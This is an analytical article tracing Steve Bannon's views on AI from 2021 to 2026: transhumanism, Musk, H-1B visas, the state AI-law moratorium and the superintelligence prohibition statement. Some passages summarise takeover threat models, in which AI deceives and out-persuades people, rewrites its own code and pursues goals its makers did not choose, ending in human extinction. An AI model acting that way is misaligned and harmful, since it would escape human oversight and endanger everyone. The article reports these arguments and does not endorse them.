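# Steve Bannon's views on artificial intelligence, 2021 to 2026

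## War Room's campaign against transhumanism, 2021 to 2024

Steve Bannon (born 1953) is an American political strategist and broadcaster, and among the loudest opponents of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on the American right. He was a naval officer, a Goldman Sachs banker and a Hollywood producer before he co-founded Breitbart News, a far-right website, in 2007. He was chief executive of Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, then White House chief strategist until August 2017. Since 2019 he has hosted War Room, a political broadcast and podcast that is the main record of his views. In early 2025 UnHerd, an online magazine, put the show's audience at hundreds of thousands, six days a week, although Spotify and other platforms had removed it.

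Bannon signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, but his opposition to the people who build AI began much earlier. For several years he focused it on transhumanism, the aim of using technology to take people beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in the 1950s, had science in general in mind, but later writers tied it to particular technologies, such as brain implants, gene editing and thinking machines.

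Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. War Room treated superintelligence and brain implants as one subject, although a person can fear the first and have no opinion on the second.

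### Bannon and Big Tech before 2021

Bannon was attacking technology companies while he still worked in the White House. The Intercept's *Steve Bannon Wants Facebook and Google Regulated Like Utilities* (2017) cited three unnamed people who had spoken with him and who said in July 2017 that he wanted the government to regulate the two companies as utilities. He reasoned that they had become as necessary to people as water or railways. He made the same proposal on the record to Newsweek, calling himself an extremist on the subject.

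By 29 August 2018 Bannon wanted to go beyond regulation. He said in a telephone call, reported by Darcy (2018) in CNN's media newsletter, that the technology companies had to be broken up, as Theodore Roosevelt had broken up the trusts. An independent board would hold their data in a "public trust", which the companies could still use, and individuals could opt in or out. He called the executives of Facebook, Twitter and Google sociopaths and said they were evil. In an interview in about March 2019 he repeated the plan, said he had called for a break-up in September 2017, and accused Senator Elizabeth Warren of copying him. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren and Steve Bannon agree on something big* summarised the interview, in which he also complained that Trump had been hosting technology executives and said that laid-off American factory workers, not new immigrants, should be trained for the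 industry's jobs.

His grievances in those years were monopoly, personal data and jobs for citizens. The religious argument came later.

### The broadcasts of February 2021

War Room took up transhumanism a month after Trump left office, while the first Covid-19 vaccines were reaching the public. Rule by experts was already a theme of the show, whose 5 February episode was titled *Of the technocrat, by the bureaucrat, for the plutocrat* (2021). *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*, published by Media Matters, records most of what Bannon and his guests said over the following weeks. Media Matters is a progressive group that monitors conservative media and is openly critical of Bannon.

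On 18 February the guest was Andrew Torba, chief executive of Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Torba said that Silicon Valley's elites thought themselves a superior race and wanted to put chips in people's brains and wrists and to hack their DNA. He said that whoever controlled the chips would control people's minds, and that ordinary people would become "digital serfs", a phrase close to the charge of technofeudalism that Bannon later adopted. Two days later the pair urged listeners to leave the existing system for a "Christian-centric economy". Torba said that men like Mark Zuckerberg meant to enslave everyone else's biology while living for ever themselves, and Bannon added, "These experiments are going on today."

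On 24 February Bannon told viewers that they would soon see "how this interconnects" with the creation of the coronavirus in a Wuhan laboratory, and said that "global elitist secularists" wanted to go beyond humanity. The passages Media Matters quotes don't explain how a laboratory virus would serve a plan to merge people with machines.

The fullest statement came on 26 February, in the War Room episode *The New Religion of the Technocracy* (2021). Bannon called transhumanism "a religion of the technocratic elite" and said that members of this elite wanted eternal life on earth because they were radical atheists and materialists. He predicted that transhumanism, like communism, would prove to be "the God that failed". He also told Trump's supporters that they were paying for the research without knowing it. Mark Jeftovic, one of the guests, compared transhumanism to the Tower of Babel and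 said he was surprised by how seriously people at the top of society now took it.

Bannon called *Homo Deus* "absolutely brilliant" and told everyone to get a copy. The bestseller, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, is about what humans may try to become once they can fend off disease and death. Media Matters objected that Harari is careful not to predict that these changes will happen, whereas Bannon presented transhumanism as an accomplished fact.

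The objection is fair on immortality but weaker on the experiments, since companies were putting implants into human brains. One of them, Blackrock Neurotech, had implanted devices in more than fifty patients by August 2023. But those devices let paralysed people type or move a robotic arm, which is quite different from giving billionaires eternal life. The closest thing to a correction from Bannon's own side came in April 2023, when his specialist on transhumanism said that careful readers of Harari would find him repeatedly warning of digital dictatorship.

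### Joe Allen, transhumanism editor

That specialist was Joe Allen. He had spent about fifteen years as an arena rigger, hanging lights and sound equipment for concert tours. According to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, he had also earned a master's at Boston University, where his subject was religion as evolution and the science of the mind help to explain it. In an August 2023 interview with The Federalist, a conservative magazine, Allen recalled that Bannon had contacted him two and a half years earlier, after reading his article in the magazine about transhumanists who hoped for digital immortality. That puts the hiring at about the time of the February broadcasts. Bannon offered Allen a job the day Allen first appeared on the show. Allen was still transhumanism editor in February 2024, when he recorded Hearts of Oak's *The Week According to Joe Allen*.

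Allen's job was to read what technologists had written and said, follow the companies, and explain both to an audience that often found the subject remote. In an April interview with the podcast Hearts of Oak (2023), he distinguished technocracy from transhumanism. He described technocracy as a way of organising society under the rule of experts through science and technology, and included digital identity schemes and central bank digital currencies in it. Transhumanism, he said, concerns the individual and is closer to a spiritual quest. It covered AI first, then robotics, brain-computer interfaces, brain stimulation and genetic engineering. He put AI first because he saw a religious idea behind it, that a machine with boundless memory and speed would become a kind of god, and that people would want to merge with it to share in its blessings.

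Allen also linked Bannon's old complaint about Big Tech to AI. *Bot Dreams*, an article in the Christian magazine Salvo, describes a segment in which he told War Room's viewers about Google's power over information. The article then discusses Google's links with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts that AI will surpass humans by mid-century, and Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind. The Salvo editor who wrote the article, which appeared in a magazine that published Allen's own work, argued that computers only process data and that only humans possess intelligence.

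### Elon Musk as a target

Bannon and Allen were attacking Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, nearly three years before Bannon openly fought him over visas for skilled foreign workers. Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!* records two War Room broadcasts, on the first and fourth of an unnamed month, in which Allen described Musk as a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots hiding inside. The broadcasts probably date from early 2022, because the same post mentions a later episode about Allen's essay on a new book by Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum. That essay, Salvo's *Killing Us Softly*, describes Schwab's 2020 book on the pandemic as a year and a half old.

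Allen objected to Musk's whole programme: an automated workforce, humanoid robots, driverless vehicles and a colony on Mars. His main objection, in effect, was that Musk was working on a godlike AI that would threaten humanity while also promoting a brain chip to protect people from it. Musk's company Neuralink made the chip. A surgeon cuts a plug out of the skull, fits a processor about the size of a coin, and threads roughly a thousand hair-thin wires into the brain to read its activity. By 2023 a monkey had learned to play a video game with one. Musk said he was building the chip because people would need a direct link to AI to understand and control it as it overtook them.

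Bannon made the attack himself before the November 2022 midterm elections, complaining on air that nobody regulated the chips or knew what would happen, according to Comic Sands' *Steve Bannon Rants About Elon Musk Putting Chips In People's Brains*. The show's line on Musk wavered somewhat. On 16 May 2023 the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones told Bannon on the show that Musk was coming over to their side, as Media Matters' *Alex Jones says Elon Musk "more and more is joining our team"* (2023) recorded. Allen told The Federalist that August that he liked Musk better than any other technology oligarch. But he noted that Musk had signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development and then, about a month later, announced his own company, xAI, to build AGI. Allen thought this naive at best and cynical at worst.

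### *Dark Aeon*

Allen made the case against transhumanism at length in *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, which has a foreword by Bannon. War Room's imprint and Skyhorse jointly published the book on 29 August 2023. Bannon's foreword and his imprint's role are good evidence that he shared the book's general thesis, but weak evidence that he agreed with any particular statement in it.

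The book runs to more than 400 pages, with thirteen chapters that readers can take in any order. They include one on Kurzweil, one comparing Harari with Musk, and one on the pandemic as a push towards digital life. The final part covers religion. In a passage quoted by Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), Allen describes transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and says billions of smartphone users have already entered its first stage. He expects implants to come next. He grants that they help paralysed patients, but worries because Musk and his competitors openly intend to move from healing to enhancement. Allen argues that people can no longer refuse a device once they need it to take part in society, a condition he calls a "digital cage". In his account, those who still refuse become "legacy humans", left in an exclusion zone, a phrase he takes from OpenAI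 head Sam Altman, who had suggested one for people unwilling to merge.

In a September 2023 interview with Hearts of Oak, Allen said that, as far as he could tell, this was not a conspiracy, because the parties fought among themselves too much. He thought the reality was worse, because ambition and the lust for power exist everywhere and technology feeds them. If the World Economic Forum were destroyed, the work would go on in Silicon Valley or Shenzhen. He scorned scares about nanobots in vaccines, which came to nothing and drew attention from slower changes, but he did count the mRNA vaccines themselves among the technologies bringing transhumanist thinking into daily life.

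Transhumanists answered these criticisms. Allen acknowledged that some of them defend a right to "morphological freedom", meaning that adults may alter their own bodies as they like. Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, had its own people debate Allen in public. In its announcement, *Philosophy*, it asked why such critics dwelt on religion and gods and not on philosophy and human intelligence. Allen dwelt on religion because he held that transhumanism was a techno-religion and that only traditional religion would save people from it.

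The book already dealt with AI escaping human control more than its title suggests, using standard arguments about existential risk. Allen writes that a sufficiently advanced AI would beat people at persuasion, deception, military strategy and gathering resources, and that systems free to rewrite their own code could "replicate and mutate like bacteria in an irradiated Petri dish". He told Hearts of Oak that the subtitle had a second meaning, taken from those transhumanists who expect machines to "replace us, if not destroy us outright". He recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as probably the best primer on how AI could go wrong.

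In April 2023 he called killer AI a diversion from the real dangers, which he said were surveillance and social control by quite modest systems. In August he said that AI might have reached its ceiling, and that his biggest fear was for children who would rely on machines and never master the skills that had kept civilisation going. In the book he describes himself as "more agnostic than true believer" about transhumanist dreams, but explains why he takes them seriously anyway: "If a thousand shots miss, the one direct hit will be all that mattered."

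Allen did not ask for a ban either. He expected that in a free America consumers would decide most of these questions by what they bought or turned down, and he advised people to keep their faith and learn to say no.

### The argument as a chain of claims

In a speech about the Cancer Moonshot, the Biden administration's programme against cancer, Bannon said that the age of "human 2.0" would arrive within the lifetime of half the room, according to remarks published by Media Matters. He said that talk of saving children was a cover, because the people funding the research wanted to be immortal. He then applied the Great Replacement, the conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white populations with immigrants, to the whole species, saying that the elites were trying to replace *Homo sapiens*.

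In Bannon's argument, with Allen's work supplying the middle steps, technology billionaires build the machines with the backing of officials and bodies like the World Economic Forum. They have no God, so they look to technology for eternal life. Ordinary people pay for the research, and its products reach them as medicine or convenience. In time nobody can work, travel or spend money without accepting these products. Humanity divides into those who have merged with machines and those who have not, until the unmerged disappear. The evidence is good for what the billionaires hoped to do, since Allen could quote Musk, Altman and Kurzweil, but thin for the claim that everyone would be forced to take part. Bannon said flatly that they were "just going to do it", while Allen, who knew the material better, expected half-realised dreams and very uneven results, more in Silicon Valley than in Kansas.

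In this argument, AI was a tool for surveillance and persuasion. It was also the reason technologists gave for merging with machines, since people would otherwise fall behind them. Only Allen developed the idea that AI might act against everyone, including its makers. Bannon was already talking about the end of the human species, but in the remarks that Media Matters and Comic Sands recorded, he blamed rich unbelievers who did not want to die.

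## The break with Musk and the technology billionaires, December 2024 to February 2025

By the end of 2024, Joe Allen had been attacking Musk on War Room for nearly three years, but Musk had become one of Trump's closest allies. He had given roughly $277 million to the campaign to re-elect Trump. Trump had picked him and Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotechnology entrepreneur, to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body meant to cut federal spending. Bannon later admitted that he tolerated Musk because of the money. Their truce ended when they quarreled about immigration.

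### The visa dispute

A few days before Christmas, Trump named Sriram Krishnan senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Krishnan, an Indian-born partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had worked at Microsoft, Meta, Snap and X, which Musk now owned. New Lines Magazine's *Musk and MAGA Fight Over Visas* traces the row to Laura Loomer, a far-right activist and Trump ally, who called the appointment "deeply disturbing". She had found a November post in which Krishnan supported removing the country limits on green cards (permanent residence permits). The United States issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and no country's nationals may take more than 7% of them, so Indian and Chinese applicants often wait a long time.

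Loomer had complained about permanent residence, but the argument soon moved to the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled foreign workers. On Christmas Day Musk wrote that there was "a permanent shortage of excellent engineering talent". Ramaswamy made the argument worse the next day by blaming American culture, which he said preferred the prom queen to the mathematics champion. That night Loomer and several other critics of Musk lost their verification badges on X, and Loomer accused him of retaliating.

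Bannon joined the dispute on War Room on Friday 27 December, in remarks reported in The New Republic's *Steve Bannon Joins War Against Elon Musk as MAGA Implodes*. He called the visa programme "a scam by the oligarchs in Silicon Valley" and said it took jobs from American citizens and gave them to foreigners who became "indentured servants" on lower pay. Musk told his critics in an obscene post that he would "go to war" on the issue, and Bannon called him a toddler.

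Over the weekend Trump took Musk's side. He told the New York Post that he had always favoured the visas, although he had campaigned against the programme in 2016 and restricted foreign workers' visas in his first term. Musk then conceded that the programme was "broken". He proposed a much higher minimum salary and a yearly charge, so that hiring from overseas would cost an employer more than hiring at home. The Independent's *Steve Bannon says there's no MAGA 'civil war'* reports that Bannon claimed victory on 30 December, when he told Loomer on War Room that Musk and his friends had "folded". They had made some concessions on pay, but Bannon had lost on the visas themselves, and Trump repeated on New Year's Eve that he hadn't changed his mind.

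### How the visa works, and how far Bannon was right

Congress created the H-1B visa in 1990 for what the law calls specialty occupations. Each year the government offers 65,000 new visas, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university, and a lottery decides who gets them. According to New Lines Magazine, people born in India have received over 70% of approved visas every year since 2015, and people born in China 12 or 13% since 2018.

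Bannon claimed that the workers were cheap, replaced Americans, and were not free. On pay, Hetzner (2024), in *Trump's MAGA base is turning on Elon Musk*, puts the minimum salary at $60,000 and calls it effectively entry-level. That leaves employers room to undercut American engineers, but it doesn't show how many do. The example of replacement is a lawsuit, then almost a decade old, alleging that Disney had made Americans train the immigrants who took over their jobs. One case shows that abuse is possible but is little evidence about the programme as a whole.

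There is better evidence that H-1B workers depend on their employers. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote that most members of one team there held H-1B visas and needed to keep their jobs to stay in the country. He called this "akin to indentured servitude". Ramaswamy had made the same comparison in September 2023, when he was running for president and promising to gut the programme, and during the dispute he said he stood by it. The phrase is still too strong, since an H-1B worker can resign, but a worker who may have to leave the country afterwards has little power to negotiate hours or pay.

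Musk said in his defence that he meant only the top 0.1% or so of engineers, and he compared the country to a sports team that has to recruit from outside to keep winning. But the programme picks applicants by lottery and sets its salary floor at entry level, so it brings in both the rare talent that Musk wanted and the routine staff that Bannon complained about. Musk's proposal to make foreign hires more expensive would have kept out some of the routine staff.

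Bannon didn't want the programme repaired, though. In *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, a National Public Radio (NPR) interview (Inskeep, 2025), he recalled Trump's promise to staple a green card to every foreign graduate's diploma. Bannon said he would rather staple an exit visa to it and give the graduate a month to leave. He added that taking the world's best minds was imperialist, because their own countries needed them. This fits badly with what he had said on 27 December, since such people are hardly cheap labour. The two arguments share only the rule that citizens come first in everything, which no change to the salary floor would have satisfied.

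### Musk's motives and his influence over Trump

In January Bannon told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that Musk was "a truly evil guy" and said he had made it his personal business to "take this guy down". He promised to limit Musk's access to the White House by Inauguration Day, 20 January. According to *Steve Bannon vows to demolish Elon Musk's political influence* (Confino, 2025), Bannon said that Musk's only aim was to become a trillionaire, and that Musk was building up wealth to turn it into power. These motives were more ordinary than the wish for eternal life that Bannon had seen in the technocratic elite in 2021, and much more plausible because Musk had just spent a fortune on an election.

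He also told Musk to go back to South Africa. Musk is a naturalised American, so Bannon was demanding more than citizenship. Many of the attacks on the visas were also about origin. New Lines Magazine describes a racist row aimed at Indians, in which many of the earliest posts came from accounts affiliated with white nationalists and MAGA trolls.

Inskeep spoke to Bannon on 17 January, three days before the inauguration. Bannon described two sets of oligarchs, the "lords of easy money" on Wall Street and the owners of what he called the apartheid state of Silicon Valley. He said the Democratic Party and Wall Street had created the second group, and that its members surrendered to Trump when they saw he was winning or had won. Musk surrendered first, he said, followed by Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the investor Marc Andreessen. Bannon believed they were to sit near Trump at the inauguration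 because the movement had broken them.

This history omits that technology investors had something to gain from Trump and were not simply captives. President Biden's regulators had been pursuing the industry, and Hetzner reports that Andreessen and other investors endorsed Trump in the hope of escaping them. Inskeep asked why Musk was dangerous if, as Bannon insisted, he had very little power. Bannon replied by crediting Musk with his backing for Trump in 2024, DOGE's attack on the federal bureaucracy, and the money and social media reach he could bring to politics in Europe.

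Bannon talked to UnHerd on 13 February, while Musk was still in the White House. He now described Musk as "the one with power at the moment" and called him an agent of Chinese influence. Yet he accepted that DOGE should have access to the private data of nearly all government employees, because Trump had said that Musk did nothing without his knowledge. Billot (2025), who conducted the interview, found this position curious. It follows from Bannon's loyalty to Trump, whom he called a "providential" figure. Bannon blamed Musk even though Trump had chosen Musk and backed the visas.

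### Technofeudalism

Bannon called the system the oligarchs wanted technofeudalism. He told Inskeep that they did not believe in the basic principles of self-government. The word was already in use on the left. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, used it the same month in *Cloud Capital vs AI* (2025). He argues that technofeudalism is driven by "cloud capital", roughly the platforms and algorithms that let their owners steer people's behaviour and charge for access. Bannon gave AI a much larger role than Varoufakis did, who distinguished cloud capital from AI services and thought the latter had always been a bubble.

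On 31 January Bannon discussed the billionaires with Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, on one of the paper's podcasts. Bannon argued that Trump was still central to a populist programme, despite the new factions in the Republican Party (Douthat 2025, *Steve Bannon on 'Broligarchs' vs. Populism*). Shortly afterwards he talked to the Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine. *An Interview with Steve Bannon* describes most of the steps by which, in his view, free citizens become dependants.

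Bannon said that the Justice Department had backed off and let Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter grow until they had no competitors. He told Billot that the companies could then staff themselves without hiring black, Hispanic or any other American workers. Once the country relied on them, he argued, they told the government that China was ahead in AI, so they had to grow, regulators must not break them up, and the public must help to pay. Bannon claimed that they wanted a $500 billion bailout and a $100 billion line of credit from the Treasury to buy bitcoin. In his view, someone earning $35,000 a year would be underwriting the richest people in the world, who would own the technology and answer to nobody.

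He modeled the last step on the 2008 financial crisis, which he described to the Salient as the origin of the populist revolt. Goldman Sachs survived because the government let it become a bank holding company and borrow cheaply. Bannon's father, frightened by the falling market, sold AT&T shares he had held for decades.

Bannon's argument against the technology companies rested on a complaint about monopoly that he had been making since 2017. The visa dispute added the worry that the companies could do without American workers. The bailout is the weak point in his argument, because he gave the figure as $500 billion and later in the same interview as $500 million, and he cited no request from any company for either sum.

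### Stargate, DeepSeek and the race with China

The larger figure probably came from Stargate, a plan for AI data centres that Trump announced on 21 January with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. In remarks archived by The American Presidency Project, Trump called it by far the largest AI infrastructure project in history. But the companies had promised to invest up to $500 billion, rather than asking the government for it. Musk wrote that they didn't have the money.

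Bannon responded two days later by rebuking Musk. He told The Washington Times (2025) that Musk was bringing a Silicon Valley feud into the White House, which was "not acceptable", and should get on with finding the $1 trillion of cuts he had promised. This complaint was about discipline, so we can't infer from it whether Bannon liked the data centres.

In the same weeks a Chinese company, DeepSeek, alarmed investors with its R1 model, released on 20 January. DeepSeek had already matched GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on a limited computing budget. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, records that shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell about 17% in one day and that Trump described the news as a wake-up call. In *DeepSeek sharpens AI arms race*, Stirewalt saw this as a problem for the populist right, which wanted the technology companies regulated and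 broken up, because Trump would need them strong and unrestrained if America was going to beat China in AI.

Bannon called himself a "super hawk" on China, so he felt the difficulty more than most. He told the Salient that the United States was in "a horrible situation" and had made a Faustian bargain. He said the oligarchs claimed that America would be finished if China controlled AI, and that this claim suited them. He asked whether the country should replace the oligarchs but did not answer. He said it would need some kind of regulation.

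A week or two later he was more definite, and Billot reports that he thought AI a greater threat than China. Vice President JD Vance had just promised at a conference in Paris that AI would grow in a way that helped workers, but Bannon expected the policy to strengthen the Chinese state and the American oligarchs. He did not ask for a faster American programme or for a halt in either interview. He later took a firmer position. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) describes a letter he signed in May 2026, when the prevailing White House view was that light regulation would win the race.

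### The return of the transhumanism charge

Bannon focused on wages and visas for only a few weeks before returning to religion. In the UnHerd interview he called Musk a "parasitic illegal immigrant" who wanted to impose "his freak experiments" on the country and "play-act as God". The first charge came from that winter's quarrel and the other two from the broadcasts of 2021. Together they portrayed Musk as a foreigner, both because he was an immigrant and because he had no respect for the country's traditions.

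In the Salient interview, Bannon gave a more careful and stronger version of his old argument. He said that AGI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and advanced chips were converging on an "enhanced" human being, and that parents would have to decide within five or ten years whether to enhance their children. He guessed that at least a third of the population would agree to implants or gene editing if it helped their golf or got a child into Harvard. Others would object as Catholics, Muslims or Jews, then see their own children falling behind. In 2021 he had simply asserted that the elites would impose their project on everyone, but competition between families could spread it without force or a plot. His numbers were guesses, but families do compete this way over schools and tutoring.

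In these interviews, Bannon presented AI as a threat to Americans because of the people who owned it or the state that captured it. He mentioned AGI to the students as one of several technologies leading to the enhanced human, and did not suggest that it might act against its makers. He complained to Billot that the richest people in America had reached the "commanding heights of the algorithmic age with no controls", by which he meant controls on the rich. He named China, AI and visas as the three subjects on which he would not give way, and promised to "pound" Musk on the podcast every day if Musk went further on any of them.

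## Jobs, human survival and the superintelligence statement, March to October 2025

Bannon spent the winter attacking the men who owned AI companies. By late spring he was saying more about what the technology itself would do, and he made two separate arguments. On economic grounds, he argued that AI would eliminate entry-level office work, especially for people under 30. He also made an existential argument that a few unaccountable laboratories were building something that could end or replace humanity. A person can accept either argument without the other, and they support different laws.

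### Entry-level jobs

On 28 May 2025 Bannon told War Room's audience that the country had to get ahead of AI or face "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30". Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) reports that he was reacting to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had just warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Bannon gave no timeframe or number, either then or when he said that AI would eviscerate "administrative, managerial, and tech jobs for people under 30". *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, quotes that second remark in a complaint about influential people who throw alarming figures around. It also cites Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, who thought half of entry-level jobs might be gone in three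 or four years.

The activist Charlie Kirk made a similar forecast on his own show that day. He then argued on X that the losers would mostly be college-educated Democrats, and that people who worked with their hands would probably be safe. This was awkward for Bannon, who claims to speak for the working class. By the autumn Bannon had linked AI to the dispute over visas, presenting foreign workers as the first threat to young citizens' jobs and machines as the second. In *Steve Bannon*, an interview of 3 October, he told Becker that science and engineering graduates were already out of work while employers kept using the "H-1B scam". He said Wall Street wanted to eliminate jobs with AI, without any constraints, even if an "AI jobs apocalypse" followed.

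He also told Becker that the high share prices of companies like Nvidia and Tesla were partly "AI fantasy", a bubble as bad as Pets.com in the 1990s. This doesn't strictly contradict his warning about jobs, since shares can be overpriced while the technology still takes jobs, but he relied on the industry's forecasts for the warning and dismissed them when discussing share prices. Jon Stokes, a software entrepreneur who interviewed Bannon that winter for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), pointed out that Amodei has a financial reason to make such forecasts, because investors who believe them will see the whole of human labour as Anthropic's market.

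Bannon proposed the old remedy of breaking up the monopolies. That seems unlikely to save a junior paralegal's job, because several smaller AI companies competing for law firms' business might automate the work faster than one large company would.

Studies from 2026 support the direction of his claim better than its size. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a gap between groups, not the share of young people who lost a job. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This French finding fits Bannon's emphasis on people at the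 start of their careers.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), on the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that another cause, such as a weak labour market, explains at least part of the decline. Bannon picked the right group to worry about. None of the three studies found anything like mass unemployment, but he set no date, so they can't show that he was wrong about the future.

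### The moratorium on state AI laws

The week before the May broadcast, the House of Representatives had passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. One provision, a form of federal preemption, would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Its Republican backers wanted to avoid rules that differed from state to state. Congress had no general AI law ready to replace the state laws it would suspend. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding.

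Resistance grew only after the House vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman who had voted for the bill, said she hadn't known the provision was in it. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision, and that Republican senators including Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Opponents on the left included Bernie Sanders and the trade unions.

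Bannon disliked the moratorium, but an ally pushed him into the final fight. Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who heads the Article III Project, called him at 8 a.m. on Monday 30 June and asked to take over the first hour of War Room, which Bannon described to The Verge reporter Nguyen as a huge request. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes Davis urging the show's viewers to call their senators and reject what he called an "AI amnesty".

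The day before, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main defender. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. But states could enforce those laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis on Sunday night arguing that the text might not protect what Blackburn wanted it to, and advocacy groups circulated it in the Senate on Monday. Bannon and Davis reportedly telephoned her office the same day. "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade," Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that night.

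Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She said that without a federal privacy law the provision could let Big Tech go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives" (FGS Global, *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2025). EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing the moratorium at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July.

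Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself backed the amendment once he saw he had lost, and the one senator who voted no opposed every amendment on principle. Bannon's share of the credit is also uncertain. Blackburn had opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, and she had the LawAI analysis to consider as well as the telephone calls. He probably helped make the compromise harder for a Republican from a conservative state to support.

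The moratorium's defeat was no victory for the existential argument. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concluded that groups hostile to the technology companies had won, mostly over child safety and other immediate harms. It suggested that a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks would probably have passed. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, whose author does worry about catastrophe, reached much the same conclusion and found no sign that such worries had moved the Senate. Bannon's remark to the Journal fits this reading, since he was objecting to powerful companies escaping the law, as he had since 2017.

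### The argument about human survival

On 28 May, in the broadcast about jobs, Bannon acknowledged that AI "may have tremendous upside for man" but said it also had an "unlimited dark side" and that somebody had to review it before it spun out of control. He didn't say what the dark side was. He was more specific on 3 October, when he told Becker that three or four companies were driving AI "with no guardrails at all". He said he meant "the ability to go to artificial general intelligence with no controls at all", not intellectual property.

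Between those two statements, War Room invited researchers who believe that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September. On 20 September MIRI (2025) announced that both men had appeared live on the show in the previous couple of days, and it quoted someone on War Room calling the book a "must read for every person in this nation". MIRI didn't name the speaker, so the endorsement can be attributed to the show but not necessarily to Bannon. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico who campaigns on AI risk, also gave War Room a 48-minute interview that month, trying out arguments that might persuade Trump's supporters.

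Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI as capable as its makers could rewrite its own code and retrain itself, with each improvement making the next one easier, and would soon far exceed any human intellect. It would have goals that its developers had been unable to choose, and would destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing them. They argue that even a well-intentioned laboratory would cause this disaster if it used the same methods.

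Bannon seems to have taken the urgency from this argument, and perhaps the focus on a handful of laboratories, but not the mechanism. In February he had complained that the richest people in America had no controls on them. In October, about two weeks after the researchers' visit, he made the same complaint about AGI itself, which was a real change. Yet in the same answer he returned to the enhanced human he had described to the Harvard students. He now called the point at which technology carries people beyond ordinary humanity the "singularity", and the result "Homo sapiens 1.5 or 2.0". He said that technology executives talked in private only about eternal life, and called this a mockery of God. He did not describe a machine with aims of its own anywhere in the interview.

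Bannon and his guests feared different outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die, while Bannon mostly expected them to turn into something else, or to fall behind those who did. Joe Allen, who had been telling War Room's audience about runaway AI since 2023, held a view between the two. He told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God", was among the most blasphemous things anyone could attempt, and that even an atheist should find it disturbing. Bannon's view came closer to the researchers' that winter, when he told Blaze Media that people could not turn back once they had gone down this path.

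Bannon gave no probability of catastrophe and no date for AGI. He told Becker that he expected the power of the technology companies to be a fundamental issue in 2026 and one of the core issues of the national debate in 2028.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), on the institute's press page, gives the text. The page is dated 27 March 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared within hours of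 the launch in October.

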